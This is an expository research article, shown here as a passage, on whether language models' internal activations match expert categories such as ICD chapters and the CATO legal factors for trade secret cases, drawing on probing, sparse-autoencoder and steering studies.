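# Do language models carve clinical and legal concepts the way expert ontologies do?

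## Expert ontologies, model internals, and five senses of sharing a category

Medicine and law both rely on systems of categories that specialists write down and revise. The best known is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), maintained by the World Health Organization. Hospitals around the world use it to record diagnoses. In its tenth revision, ICD-10, a heart attack has the code I21, which falls in the block for ischaemic heart diseases (I20 to I25), within the chapter on diseases of the circulatory system. This placement is public, so anyone can check it and dispute it.

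A large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it, contains no such register. It can still describe a heart attack, tell it from heartburn and list the usual treatments, so it must somehow distinguish heart attacks from other things. It may or may not also group them with angina and varicose veins, as the ICD does, and "group" could mean several things here. Researchers have begun to compare expert classifications with the numbers that models compute internally. Some want to audit medical and legal software. Others are concerned with AI safety, because people can check what a model has learned only if they can translate between its categories and their own.

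### What expert ontologies are for

An expert ontology is an explicit system of categories and relations maintained by specialists. The simplest kind is a taxonomy, which has only broader and narrower categories. Each system below serves a purpose that explains much about where it draws the boundaries between categories.

The ICD exists to count deaths and cases of disease. Health agencies use it for statistics, and in many countries insurers use it to determine what they pay hospitals. Counting a death twice would make the totals wrong, so ICD-10 gives each disease one main place in one of its 22 chapters. The American version for diagnoses, ICD-10-CM, has over 70,000 codes, according to *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Its predecessor, ICD-9-CM, had 17 disease chapters, which *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) likens to the specialties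 of hospital departments. Some placements are conventions. For example, ICD-10 puts strokes in the chapter on the circulatory system, but ICD-11 moved them to the chapter on the nervous system.

SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology with more than 350,000 concepts, is used to write patient records. Counts across its categories don't have to add up to a total, so a concept can have several parents. Bacterial pneumonia is both an infectious disease and a lung disease in SNOMED CT, while ICD-10 allows only one parent and puts it under lung diseases. SNOMED CT also defines concepts by relations, so a heart attack has a site, the heart muscle, and a kind of damage, tissue death from lack of blood.

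The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) defines disorders by checklist. A major depressive episode requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks. A patient with four symptoms falls outside the category, however similar they may be to a patient with five.

In law, EuroVoc is a thesaurus for indexing European Union documents, so that a search in one official language finds texts in the others. Shaheen, Wohlgenannt and Filtz (2020), in *Large Scale Legal Text Classification Using Transformer Models*, count 21 domains, 127 "microthesauri" below them, around 600 top terms and about 7,000 concepts in all. For example, "legislative period" falls under the top term "powers of parliament", which belongs to the microthesaurus on parliament in the politics domain. Indexers usually attach labels from the lowest level, about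 five to a document.

CATO factors have a different purpose and come from research on how lawyers argue from precedent. All 26 apply to trade secret disputes. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) describes a factor as a stereotypical fact pattern that favours one side and that other facts can outweigh. Factors sit between the raw facts of a case and its legal outcome. The distinctions between them can be fine. For example, F16 applies if someone *could* have learned the information by taking the product apart, and F25 applies if the defendant did so.

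### Knowing the code and having the concept

The obvious way to test whether a model shares the ICD's categories is to ask it for codes. Several groups did this in 2024, with poor results. In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) gave models the name of a concept and asked for its identifier. GPT-4, the best of the four models they tried, returned the right ICD-10 code for 37.5% of 11,494 diagnoses. Its accuracy was 12.7% on the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes and their products do.

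In *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, Lee and Lindsey (2024) gave eight models ICD codes and asked for the matching names. Five models, including GPT-4, named every ICD chapter correctly, but all eight had trouble with individual codes, especially in random order. When the researchers added made-up codes to the list and asked for the names of only the real ones, GPT-4 left out the fakes about a third of the time and the other models never did.

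Multiple choice is easier for a model because it only has to recognise the answer. *MedConceptsQA* (Ben Shoham and Rappoport, 2024) offers four descriptions for each code, so guessing would score 25%. On ICD-9-CM, GPT-4 scored 95% when the wrong options came from anywhere in the classification and 47% when they came from codes at most two steps away in the hierarchy. Models with special medical training scored close to chance even on the easy questions, but one of them answered B almost every time, which seems to reflect trouble with the format more than a lack of medical knowledge.

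Current models do better, but unevenly. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on this benchmark's ICD-10-CM questions. On the easy questions, large open models averaged 94.5%, while models with fewer than seven billion parameters averaged 41.4%. Free recall remains much harder, at least for open models. *Probing the Intrinsic Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Medical Classifications* (Lunardi, Roitero and Della Mea, 2026) tested eight open models with no way to look anything up. The best, Llama-3.1-70B, gave the right code for 31.9% of ICD-10 entries and 0.3% of entries in the newer ICD-11.

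The evidence on the strongest models comes from billing work, which mixes recall with reading patients' notes and following coding rules. On Vals AI's *MedCode* (2026), a benchmark with samples labeled by certified professional coders, Claude Opus 5 led with 63.57% on 29 October 2026. The best score in an earlier round was 55.92%. Results from Yock and colleagues give some idea of how much of the remaining difficulty is recall. They had Claude Opus 4.6 code the same hospital notes with and without tools for searching the official code books. With the tools, its F1, a score that balances missed codes against wrong ones, rose from 0.18 to 0.35 on rare codes but only from 0.50 to 0.58 on common ones. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) found that models working from a prompt alone also lost marks because they often put codes where the scoring program could not find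 them.

Recalling codes doesn't settle whether a model has the *category*. A cardiologist may understand a particular kind of heart attack without being able to recite its code, and a spreadsheet can hold every code without having any concepts. Recall seems to depend mostly on how often a model has seen the code. Bombieri and colleagues sorted concepts by how many web pages contained both the name and the code, and GPT-4's accuracy closely followed that order, with rank correlations of 0.92 for ICD-10 and 0.98 for the Gene Ontology. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) reports the same kind of dependence for the Human Phenotype Ontology, a list of signs of disease, where GPT-4o found 8.8% of the identifiers.

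Some identifiers can only be memorised. You cannot work out the number GO:0001822 from the term "kidney development", for example. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) trained models further on pairs of terms and identifiers. The models learned to match gene symbols to proteins they had not seen in training, but they could not do the same for new terms and the arbitrary numbers of the Gene Ontology and the Human Phenotype Ontology.

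Lunardi and colleagues measured how far each wrong code lay from the correct one in the hierarchy. For ICD-10, the average distance was between 2.9 and 4.8 steps, depending on the model, out of a possible 14, and in 290 of 320 test configurations the errors were significantly closer to the correct code than random codes would be. This might be because the models grasp which diseases belong together, or because the characters in an ICD-10 code indicate its place in the hierarchy. Every circulatory code begins with I, for example, so a model that remembers the first character or two and gets the rest wrong will still produce a nearby code.

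The Gene Ontology offers a cleaner check because its numbers carry no such clue. GPT-4's wrong identifiers there tended to belong to concepts whose names resembled the correct concept's name. On average, the two names shared about a third of their combined words. This is modest evidence of structure, and it concerns names rather than biology. Lunardi and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-70B could describe 2,131 ICD-10 codes exactly but failed to produce 1,189 of them when given the description. This counts against the idea that the model stores each concept once with a code attached.

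### Reading a model's internal states

What the model computes when it reads about a patient is a better basis for comparison than code strings. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an *activation*, a vector of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Qwen3-8B, one of the open models that Zhang and Ashley study, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. An *embedding* is a single vector that stands for a whole word, text or code. One common way to get an embedding of a passage is to average the activations of all its tokens.

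A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tries to read a category from these vectors while the model itself stays fixed. Write $h$ for the activation. A logistic probe gives each of its numbers a weight, adds them up and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training uses cases that people have labelled, with $y = 1$ for a heart attack and $y = 0$ for anything else. It chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise

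$$-\sum \big[\, y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where the last term discourages extreme weights. The vector $w$ is then a direction in the model's activation space: the further a passage lies along it, the more confidently the probe answers "heart attack". A cruder method skips the training and takes the average activation inside the category minus the average outside it.

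Researchers usually score a probe by its *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a random case from the category above a random case from outside it. Suppose a probe gives three notes about heart attacks the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two notes about other conditions the scores 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a heart-attack note with a note about another condition, and the heart-attack note scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.5. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Because AUC depends only on ranking, it does not change with how common the category is, which makes it convenient for comparing categories of different sizes. But when the category is rare, a probe with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms.

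A probe looks for a category that people have chosen beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) gets no such instruction. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + c), \qquad \hat h = a + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, called a *feature*, and $f_i$ is its strength for the given input. The SAE also learns $W$, $c$ and $a$, and ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$, which pushes the rebuilt vector $\hat h$ to resemble the original and most strengths to be zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the largest strengths. The SAEs that Zhang and Ashley use for Qwen3-8B keep 100 of 65,536 strengths for each token.

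This training uses no human labels, so features are the closest thing available to a model's own units. But another SAE trained on the same activations may divide them into different features.

### Five senses of sharing a category

With these tools, "the model shares the ICD's category of circulatory disease" splits into five claims, each with its own test.

| Sense | What has to be true | Example |
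|---|---|---|
| Readable | A simple classifier trained on activations ranks new cases from the category above new cases from outside it. | A probe tells notes about circulatory disease from other notes. |
| Used | Changing activations along the category's direction changes the output in the way the category predicts, and an equally large change in a random direction does not. | With the circulatory direction removed, the model stops suggesting a cardiologist. |
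| Similar | Items that are close in the ontology are close in the model, so that the two tables of pairwise distances correlate. | A heart attack lies nearer to angina than to appendicitis. |
| Nested | What marks a case as a member of the ontology's broader category is part of what marks it as a member of the narrower one. | The direction for heart attacks contains the direction for circulatory disease. |
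| Matched by one of the model's own units | A single feature, found without labels, is active on cases in the category and inactive on others. | One SAE feature responds to circulatory disease and to little else. |

The senses are not all independent. A category with a matching feature is also readable, because a classifier can rely on that feature alone. Steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to see whether the output changes, usually starts from a direction found with a probe or a difference of averages, so most demonstrations that a model uses a category start with a readable one. In principle, a model could use a category that no linear probe detects, if it stored the information nonlinearly. Similarity differs from nesting because the distance between two concepts is the same in both directions, while nesting requires that one contain the other, as circulatory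 disease contains heart attack.

Readability is the easiest of the five to establish, and it can hold without the other four. For example, a tiny model might sort patients into emergencies and routine cases. Its activation has two numbers, which are its only units, and it outputs "emergency" whenever their sum exceeds 10.

| Diagnosis | ICD-10 chapter | Activation | Sum | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
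| Heart attack | Circulatory | (10, 9) | 19 | 1 |
| Varicose veins | Circulatory | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Appendicitis | Digestive | (9, 10) | 19 | −1 |
| Acid reflux | Digestive | (1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A probe with the weights (1, −1) separates the two ICD chapters perfectly, with an AUC of 1, so "circulatory" can be read from the model's representations. But the model doesn't use it to produce its answer. Moving the heart attack along the probe's direction to (9, 10), where appendicitis sits, leaves the sum at 19 and the answer at "emergency". The distances don't match the ICD chapters either, since the heart attack is 1.4 units from appendicitis but 11.3 from varicose veins, which is in the same chapter as the heart attack.

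Nesting fails too. Subtracting the average of the other three diagnoses from the heart attack vector leaves about (6, 4.7), which is 7 degrees from the direction that separates emergencies from routine cases and 83 degrees from the circulatory direction. In this model, a heart attack is a kind of emergency and hardly a kind of circulatory disease. Neither number alone matches the chapter, since the first is 9 for appendicitis and only 2 for varicose veins.

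The boundary between the chapters came from the labels used to train the probe, and the model's numbers just happened to be separable along it. Many more boundaries of this kind are possible in an activation with thousands of numbers.

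## Reading legal factors from a model's activations

Zhang and Ashley used linear probes to look for all 26 CATO factors in three small open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3-8B). The probes found every factor in every model, with AUCs between 0.998 and 1.000. However, the test was easy, so these near-perfect scores may not mean that the models have the concepts.

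### The passages and the probes

Real trade secret cases are long and mix several factors with disputed facts. To study one factor at a time, Zhang and Ashley had a language model, Tencent's Hy3, write passages of two to four sentences, each around a single factor. A second model compared every passage with the definitions of all 26 factors, and a third settled disagreements. They kept a passage only if these checks confirmed its factor and any other factor followed logically from that one. This left 6,992 passages with a factor, at least 217 for each factor, and 901 with none. The labels seem sound, since human judgment matched them on 217 of 220 passages in a blind audit.

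For each passage, the researchers averaged a model's activations over all tokens but the first, at roughly a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its layers. They trained the probes on about half the passages and tested them on the rest. The negative examples for a factor included passages about other factors, so the probe for bribery had to rank passages about bribery above those about deception as well as above neutral business stories. The published AUC is the highest of the three layers' scores on the test passages, which inflates it, though only slightly when the scores are this close to 1.

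They also tried to detect each factor with a single SAE feature. They picked the feature that best separated the training passages and tested it on the test passages. At each factor's best layer, these features scored between 0.86 and 1.00. F26, where the defendant got the information by deception, scored at least 0.999 in all three models. The lowest score, 0.861 in Qwen3-1.7B, was for F14, where the defendant used materials that were under confidentiality restrictions. Perhaps F14 is harder because restrictions also appear under other factors. For comparison, sets of five random features averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 at the middle layer.

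Even with the high AUCs of the single-feature readouts, most of the passages they flag could be false alarms. The median AUC was 0.961 in two of the models and 0.972 in the third. Each factor accounts for about 135 of the 3,961 test passages. Suppose a readout catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, its AUC is about 0.965. It would produce roughly 120 correct hits and 380 false alarms.

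### What the wording gives away

Zhang and Ashley trained another classifier without access to any model's activations. It counts the words and pairs of adjacent words in a passage, gives more weight to those rare in the collection, and adds up the result. This method, TF-IDF, also achieved a near-perfect AUC.

So the activations contain the information, but so does the wording of the text, and a network that only kept track of the words it had read would pass the test without any legal understanding. For example, three of the four printed examples for F19, the factor that the plaintiff took no security measures, include the phrase "on a shared drive with no access controls", even though the examples vary in industry, type of information and narrative style. A classifier that had learned this phrase would get those three right without representing the concept of a security measure.

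The baseline also leaves almost no room to measure what the activations add, because the words alone already score close to 1 on the CATO passages. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured this kind of gain in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They first built a strong error detector from the information available in a model's output, then added the model's internal states. The AUC rose by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice. Testing the internal states alone would not have shown how small the gain was.

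Another limitation is that Hy3 wrote both the training and the test passages, and some positive and negative passages differ in length, as Zhang and Ashley acknowledge. A probe can learn patterns specific to one source and fail on text from another. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that probes meant to detect made-up answers did not transfer even between similar question-answering tasks. Nobody has yet run the CATO probes on judicial opinions, which Zhang and Ashley name as the next step.

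Single features have a similar weakness. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes features that separate reasoning from other text because they detect a cue word. Steering with such a feature makes the model more likely to produce the cue, but the feature carries no information about the reasoning. The near-perfect feature for F26 could also be detecting cue words, such as "posed" and "pretended", if stories about deception tend to contain them.

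The models may well have the factors, but the experiment cannot distinguish a model that has the legal concept from one that has only the vocabulary. Without an intervention on the activations, it also cannot show that the models use either.

### "Could have" and "did"

F16 and F25 are useful for testing the difference because they share most of their vocabulary. Suppose a rival could have learned a pump's valve settings by taking the pump apart, but bribed an employee for them instead. F16 applies because the settings could be reverse engineered, but F25 doesn't because the rival didn't reverse engineer them. Both factors favour the defendant. F16 does so by casting doubt on whether the settings were much of a secret, and F25 by offering a lawful explanation of how the defendant learned them, which the briber lacks.

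The probe on Qwen3-1.7B's full activations suggests that the model distinguishes the legal factors F16 and F25, even though the best single feature for both is the same one, number 20148 at layer 7.

Anyone who has reverse-engineered a product could do so, so F25 implies F16. Zhang and Ashley leave passages that imply F16 out of its negative examples, which means that the F16 scores say nothing about telling the two apart. The F25 scores do, because passages that express only F16 count as negatives there. If the factors are about equally common, these passages make up 3.5% of the negatives. An AUC over a mixed group is the weighted average of the AUCs over its parts. A readout that was perfect on everything else and could only guess between F25 and F16 would therefore score

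$$0.965 \times 1 + 0.035 \times 0.5 \approx 0.98.$$

The full probe scored at least 0.998. Even if all its errors fell on the F16 passages, its AUC on those alone would be about $1 - 0.002/0.035 \approx 0.94$. So the activations do separate the two factors, at least as Hy3 words them. The shared feature scored 0.951 for F25, but a feature that didn't distinguish the factors at all could score as high as 0.98. The published figures therefore don't show whether the shared feature is completely insensitive to the difference or partly sensitive to it, for example by responding more strongly when someone actually takes the product apart.

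The same feature, out of 32,768 in that SAE, ranked first in two separate comparisons. It probably responds to reverse engineering as a topic. The model may still mark the difference in some other way, such as through the runner-up for F25 or several features together.

In the other two models, F16 and F25 have separate best features. A larger dictionary could explain this for Qwen3-8B but not for Gemma-2 2B, whose SAE has only 16,384 features. Training a second SAE on Qwen3-1.7B would help show whether the sharing comes from the model or from one particular dictionary.

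F24 and F27 may deserve more attention. F24 applies when the information was available from public sources, and F27 when the plaintiff disclosed it in a public forum. The two factors share a best feature in both Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, which come from different developers. As with reverse engineering, one factor describes a state of affairs and the other an act closely tied to it. Single features may tend to miss this distinction, but two pairs are weak evidence of a pattern.

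### A test that word counts cannot pass

To separate the legal fact from the wording, a test needs passages in which the words stay the same and the fact changes. Zhang and Ashley suggest, for instance, a story in which someone other than the plaintiff takes the security measures. For F16 and F25, sets of four passages would work:

| Passage | F16 | F25 |
|---|---|---|
| The rival could learn the settings by buying the manual or by taking the pump apart. It did the latter. | Yes | Yes |
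| The rival could learn the settings by buying the manual or by taking the pump apart. It did the former. | Yes | No |
| The rival could learn the settings by taking the pump apart or by buying the manual. It did the latter. | Yes | No |
| The rival could learn the settings by taking the pump apart or by buying the manual. It did the former. | Yes | Yes |

A classifier that adds up weights for words and word pairs does no better than chance on these passages. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the totals it gives to the two orders of the first sentence, and $b_L$ and $b_F$ the totals for "latter" and "former". The passages with F25 score $a_1 + b_L$ and $a_2 + b_F$, and those without it score $a_1 + b_F$ and $a_2 + b_L$. If "latter" has the higher total, $a_1 + b_L$ is higher than $a_1 + b_F$, but $a_2 + b_F$ is lower than $a_2 + b_L$. The other two comparisons depend only on $a_1$ and $a_2$, and they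 cancel in the same way. The passage with F25 therefore scores higher in exactly half of the four comparisons, counting ties as half, so the AUC is 0.5 whatever the weights are.

The probe should be trained to detect F25 in ordinary passages, then tested on hundreds of such sets, with varied wording and labels confirmed by lawyers. A score well above 0.5 would mean that the probe uses information that word counts don't contain. A low score would be harder to interpret, since a small model might fail to track what "former" and "latter" refer to. The test also needs edits that change the wording but not the legal fact, and these should barely change the probe's score.

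Baral (2026) built half of this comparison in *LexFlip*, though the purpose was to check the automatic scores used to judge whether a simplified legal text keeps its meaning. The set contains 373 small edits to two Quebec statutes on car insurance and road safety. Each edit reverses the legal force of a sentence, for example by replacing *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"), and on average the original and edited sentences share 93% of their combined tokens. On a scale from an identical sentence to an unrelated one, the edits moved seven embedding-based scores by only 2% to 4%. The score from a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another moved by 67%, though Baral notes that the model's training data probably contained many similar edits. The set lacks the meaning-preserving paraphrases needed for the other half of the comparison.

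This is a warning about embeddings, but a probe may still be able to read the difference between "must" and "may". Even a small difference is enough if it points in the same direction each time. Paired passages are well suited to finding such a direction, and *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) uses them this way for privacy norms. It subtracts the activation for an inappropriate flow of information from the activation for an appropriate one, then looks for the main direction in which these differences vary.

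The closest work to the missing test is on Chinese criminal law. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 pairs of cases covering 261 charges. The two versions of a case differ in one decisive condition, such as whether the defendant was culpable, so the facts establish the charge in only one. The researchers measured how the model's activations differed between the versions at the three tokens just before its answer, and averaged this difference over pairs the model had judged correctly. In new pairs where the model had wrongly found the charge established in both versions, adding the average difference to the activations for the unsupported charge weakened the guilty verdict, most clearly near layer 22 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. Adding random directions weakened it less.

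So these models' activations differ consistently across cases when a decisive fact changes, but it is less clear what the differences represent. Just before an answer, the activations probably reflect which answer is coming, so the direction could represent "not guilty" in general and have little to do with culpability or any other legal condition. Consistent with this, pushing the activations along this direction hard enough to correct a wrong verdict also tended to weaken the correct guilty verdict in the matching case. Measuring the activations earlier, at the words that state the condition, would be a better test of whether the models represent the legal category.

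### How thin the other legal evidence is

Other evidence is limited. Most of the remaining work is about legal tasks more than legal concepts, and none of it tests a probe for a named concept, such as a CATO factor, on real judgments.

In a small early study, *Impacts of Continued Legal Pre-Training and IFT on LLMs' Latent Representations*, Ho (2024) compared Mistral 7B with two versions of SaulLM, which is Mistral after further training on legal text. Ho used seven text sequences, each containing a phrase that stood for one legal concept, such as a condition, a role or a prohibited action, and measured how much attention the phrase received from each of the models' 1,024 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. After training on legal text alone, the heads tended to attend less to the phrase for six of the seven concepts. Training to follow instructions then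 reversed or reduced this change. For four of the concepts, the average change in a layer rarely exceeded one percentage point in either direction.

The attention patterns were no closer to the lawyers' categories. In a sentence about the "notice of retrenchment" that an employer must give a worker, legal training changed the attention to "notice" and "of" but not to the pieces of "retrenchment". Ho concluded that what the model had learned did not match human-defined legal concepts. Seven sequences are weak evidence for that conclusion, and Ho calls the study preliminary. Attention also shows where information flows, not what an activation contains. A model could gather the whole phrase into a single token's activation, and an attention map would miss this even though a probe would find it.

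Bhupatiraju, Chen and Venkataramanan (2024) found in *Mapping the Geometry of Law Using Natural Language Processing* that vectors for US federal appeals court judgments distinguish courts by period and legal topic. They used Doc2Vec, an older method that learns one vector per document, so the finding is more about patterns in legal text than about the internal states of a large language model.

Later work gives more reason to worry about wording. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (Belew, 2025) compared four small models on spotting sentences in which a court overrules earlier law. A model with no special legal training reached an F1 of 0.962, and the best legal models reached 0.970. The other sentences in that dataset were random ones from judgments, so the overruling sentences are easy to tell apart from them. Legal training helped more with choosing the correct holding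 of a cited case from five options, where F1 rose from 0.620 to 0.687. Belew traced most of the differences between the models to how each splits text into tokens.

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, searched seven models for the neurons, or individual units, that matter most on three legal benchmarks covering Chinese, US and Swiss law. The three sets of neurons overlapped relatively strongly in five of the models, which could mean that those models have neurons for law in general. But in four models they also overlapped substantially with the neurons for medical questions and everyday physics. All the tests were multiple choice, so some of the shared neurons may help with picking an option. Oddly, switching off random neurons in Gemma-3-12B as a control raised its score on the Chinese benchmark from 28.5% to 51.6%,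 which suggests that the original score was not a clean measure of legal ability.

*Peeking Inside LLMs* (Santra, Datta and Ghosh, 2026) uses real cases: judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and appeals to the Supreme Court of India. Three open models predicted the outcomes with only 54% to 61% accuracy. The researchers then trained a small network to classify a model's predictions as right or wrong from its activations. The network's AUC was above 0.85 in most settings but fell to 0.65 in one. Reversing the predictions it marked as wrong raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the Indian cases from 55% to as much as 75%.

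The small network may have learned to predict court outcomes from whatever the activations retain of the text, rather than finding legal knowledge that the model failed to report. It had thousands of decided cases to learn from, and with only two possible outcomes, anyone who knows the model's prediction and whether it is right also knows what the court decided. A classifier trained on the words of the same cases might have done as well, but Santra and colleagues did not include one.

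## Diagnostic chapters: from readable to used

The legal probes showed that categories are readable, but not whether the models use them. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* now tests this directly for broad diagnostic categories. It looks for the 17 disease chapters of ICD-9-CM in eleven open models, then pushes the models' activations towards the right chapter to test whether their answers shift the same way. The answers shift by a few percentage points in the Qwen models but barely change in most of the Gemma models.

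### Why readable information can be idle

Each layer of a language model adds to the activation it receives, so information from an early layer can still be present many layers later, even if no later layer uses it. A probe can detect this unused information. It can also detect information that only correlates with what the model uses, like the circulatory chapter in the tiny model that sorted emergencies from routine cases.

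One way to test whether a model uses information is to delete it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the words around them. They trained a probe to read a property of each word from BERT's final activations, removed the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe beat guessing the most common label. Probes could read parts of speech with 92% accuracy, and deleting that information cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Probes could also read whether a word began a phrase, with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information left word prediction at 94%. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, so this result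 applies only to the final activations.

A direction can affect a model's output even when most of its components have little effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a probe for true and false statements into SAE features. They instructed the model, Gemma-2-9B, to answer wrongly. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

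In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 short patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. The model flagged only 65 of the 144, yet a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues take this to mean that the model has near-perfect knowledge it fails to act on. But the probe may partly be detecting where each case came from. A doctor wrote 132 of the hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a classifier that could only tell those two sources apart would have an AUC of about 0.83.

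Basu and colleagues also tried steering, which replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $v$ is the category's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the category, which should make the matching answers less likely if the model uses it. The best of their methods corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and spoiled 4 of the 65 correct detections. Raising the SAE features most associated with hazards changed no answers at all, and neither did raising random features. The intervention may simply have been too weak to test anything.

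### A direction for each chapter

The chapter study uses discharge summaries, the reports that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, from a research database called MIMIC-IV. The researchers labeled each summary with the ICD-9-CM chapter of its main diagnosis code. They kept at most 1,000 summaries per chapter, which left 8,617 in total. They used half of these to find directions and choose settings, and the other half to measure results. They studied eleven models, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and six from Google's Gemma family. The models have between 4 and 30 billion parameters, and three of them had extra medical training.

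To find a chapter's direction, the researchers averaged a model's activations over all the tokens in a note and passed the result through an SAE. They then multiplied each feature's direction $d_i$ by the difference between its average strength inside and outside the chapter, and added up the results:

$$v_C = \sum_i \big(\bar f_i^{\,\text{in}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{out}}\big)\, d_i$$

A feature that is much stronger in circulatory notes than in other notes adds a lot to the circulatory direction, and one that is equally strong in all notes adds nothing.

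The diagnostic chapters are fairly easy to read from the models' activations. The best single feature for a chapter reaches an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma family. A probe on the full activation, which gives a rough ceiling, reaches 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models. Readability is almost the same at every layer, including the earliest. Early layers do little more than identify the words, so much of the signal may come from vocabulary. Zhang and Ashley had a word-count classifier for comparison, but the chapter study reports none.

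The directions partly carry over to text in another style. On excerpts from patients' questions, with no further training, the AUC for Qwen3.5-27B fell only from 0.868 to 0.815. For Qwen3-8B-Base it fell from 0.792 to 0.630, losing more than half of its margin over guessing.

To check what the features respond to, the researchers took the ten best for each chapter and counted how many were active on different kinds of text. In the Qwen family, the averages were:

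| Text | Active features, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Full notes from the chapter | 10 |
| A bare diagnosis, such as "acute myocardial infarction" | 2.0 to 2.7 |
| The chapter's title | 1.3 to 2.9 |
| Full notes from a neighbouring chapter | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Sentences about geography, sports and food | at most 0.016 |

The researchers conclude that the features respond more to the clinical story than to the name of a disease, but a discharge summary is far longer than a diagnosis, so a feature has many more chances to activate somewhere in it. Notes from the neighbouring chapters are a better comparison because they are also long, and the features barely activate in them.

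That result is suspiciously good. If a feature were active on every note in its chapter and on 6% of notes in the neighboring chapter, its AUC for separating the two groups would be at least 0.94, which is higher than the best single features achieve against all the other chapters together. The 10 in the first row was most likely assumed rather than measured. The study says it holds "by construction" because the features had the highest AUCs, but a high AUC doesn't guarantee that a feature is active on every note.

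### Steering, and four ways it could mislead

For the steering test, a model read a discharge summary and chose its chapter from 17 lettered options. The researchers added the true chapter's direction at the last token before the answer. They tried ten strengths, five of them negative, at every layer and picked the best combination of strength and layer using the first half of the notes. They then measured how much the probability of the correct letter rose on the second half.

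The study includes four controls because a rise alone would not show that the model uses the chapter. One of them, shuffled labels, comes from work on probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in a vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored about the same on the real ones (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its high score is much weaker evidence of what the activations contain.

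The chapter study shuffles the chapter labels among the notes and repeats the whole search for directions. Random groups of notes share no disease, so if the directions found for them also helped, the cause would be the search procedure, which might, for example, favour features that are active on clinical text in general. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's random tags, the shuffled labels follow no rule that a probe could memorise and apply to new notes, so this control tests the search rather than the power of the probe.

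The wrong-chapter control pushes a circulatory note towards another chapter, such as digestive, and checks the probability of the *circulatory* letter. This rules out that any push towards medical content helps. Pushes of the same strength in random directions show how much the answer changes from the size of the push alone.

The last control tests whether the chapter directions are just directions for the answer letters. A model turns its final activation into a score for each possible next token, and every token has a direction that raises its own score. If the circulatory direction were just the direction for the letter H, steering would raise the right answer's score without involving any medical category. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the chapter directions are almost at right angles to the letter directions, with an average cosine of 0.003, and adding the letter directions did not reproduce the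 effect.

The study gives figures for the random directions in each model, but none for the shuffled labels, and none for the wrong chapters in this task. Its main results are these:

| Model | Probability of the correct letter | Change with steering | Change minus that from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.376 | +0.0685 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 0.465 | +0.0515 | +0.033 |
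| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 0.422 | +0.0692 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.581 | +0.0406 | +0.057 |
| II-Medical-8B (Qwen family) | 0.111 | +0.0780 | +0.064 |
| Gemma-3-4B, pretrained | 0.099 | +0.0058 | +0.041 |
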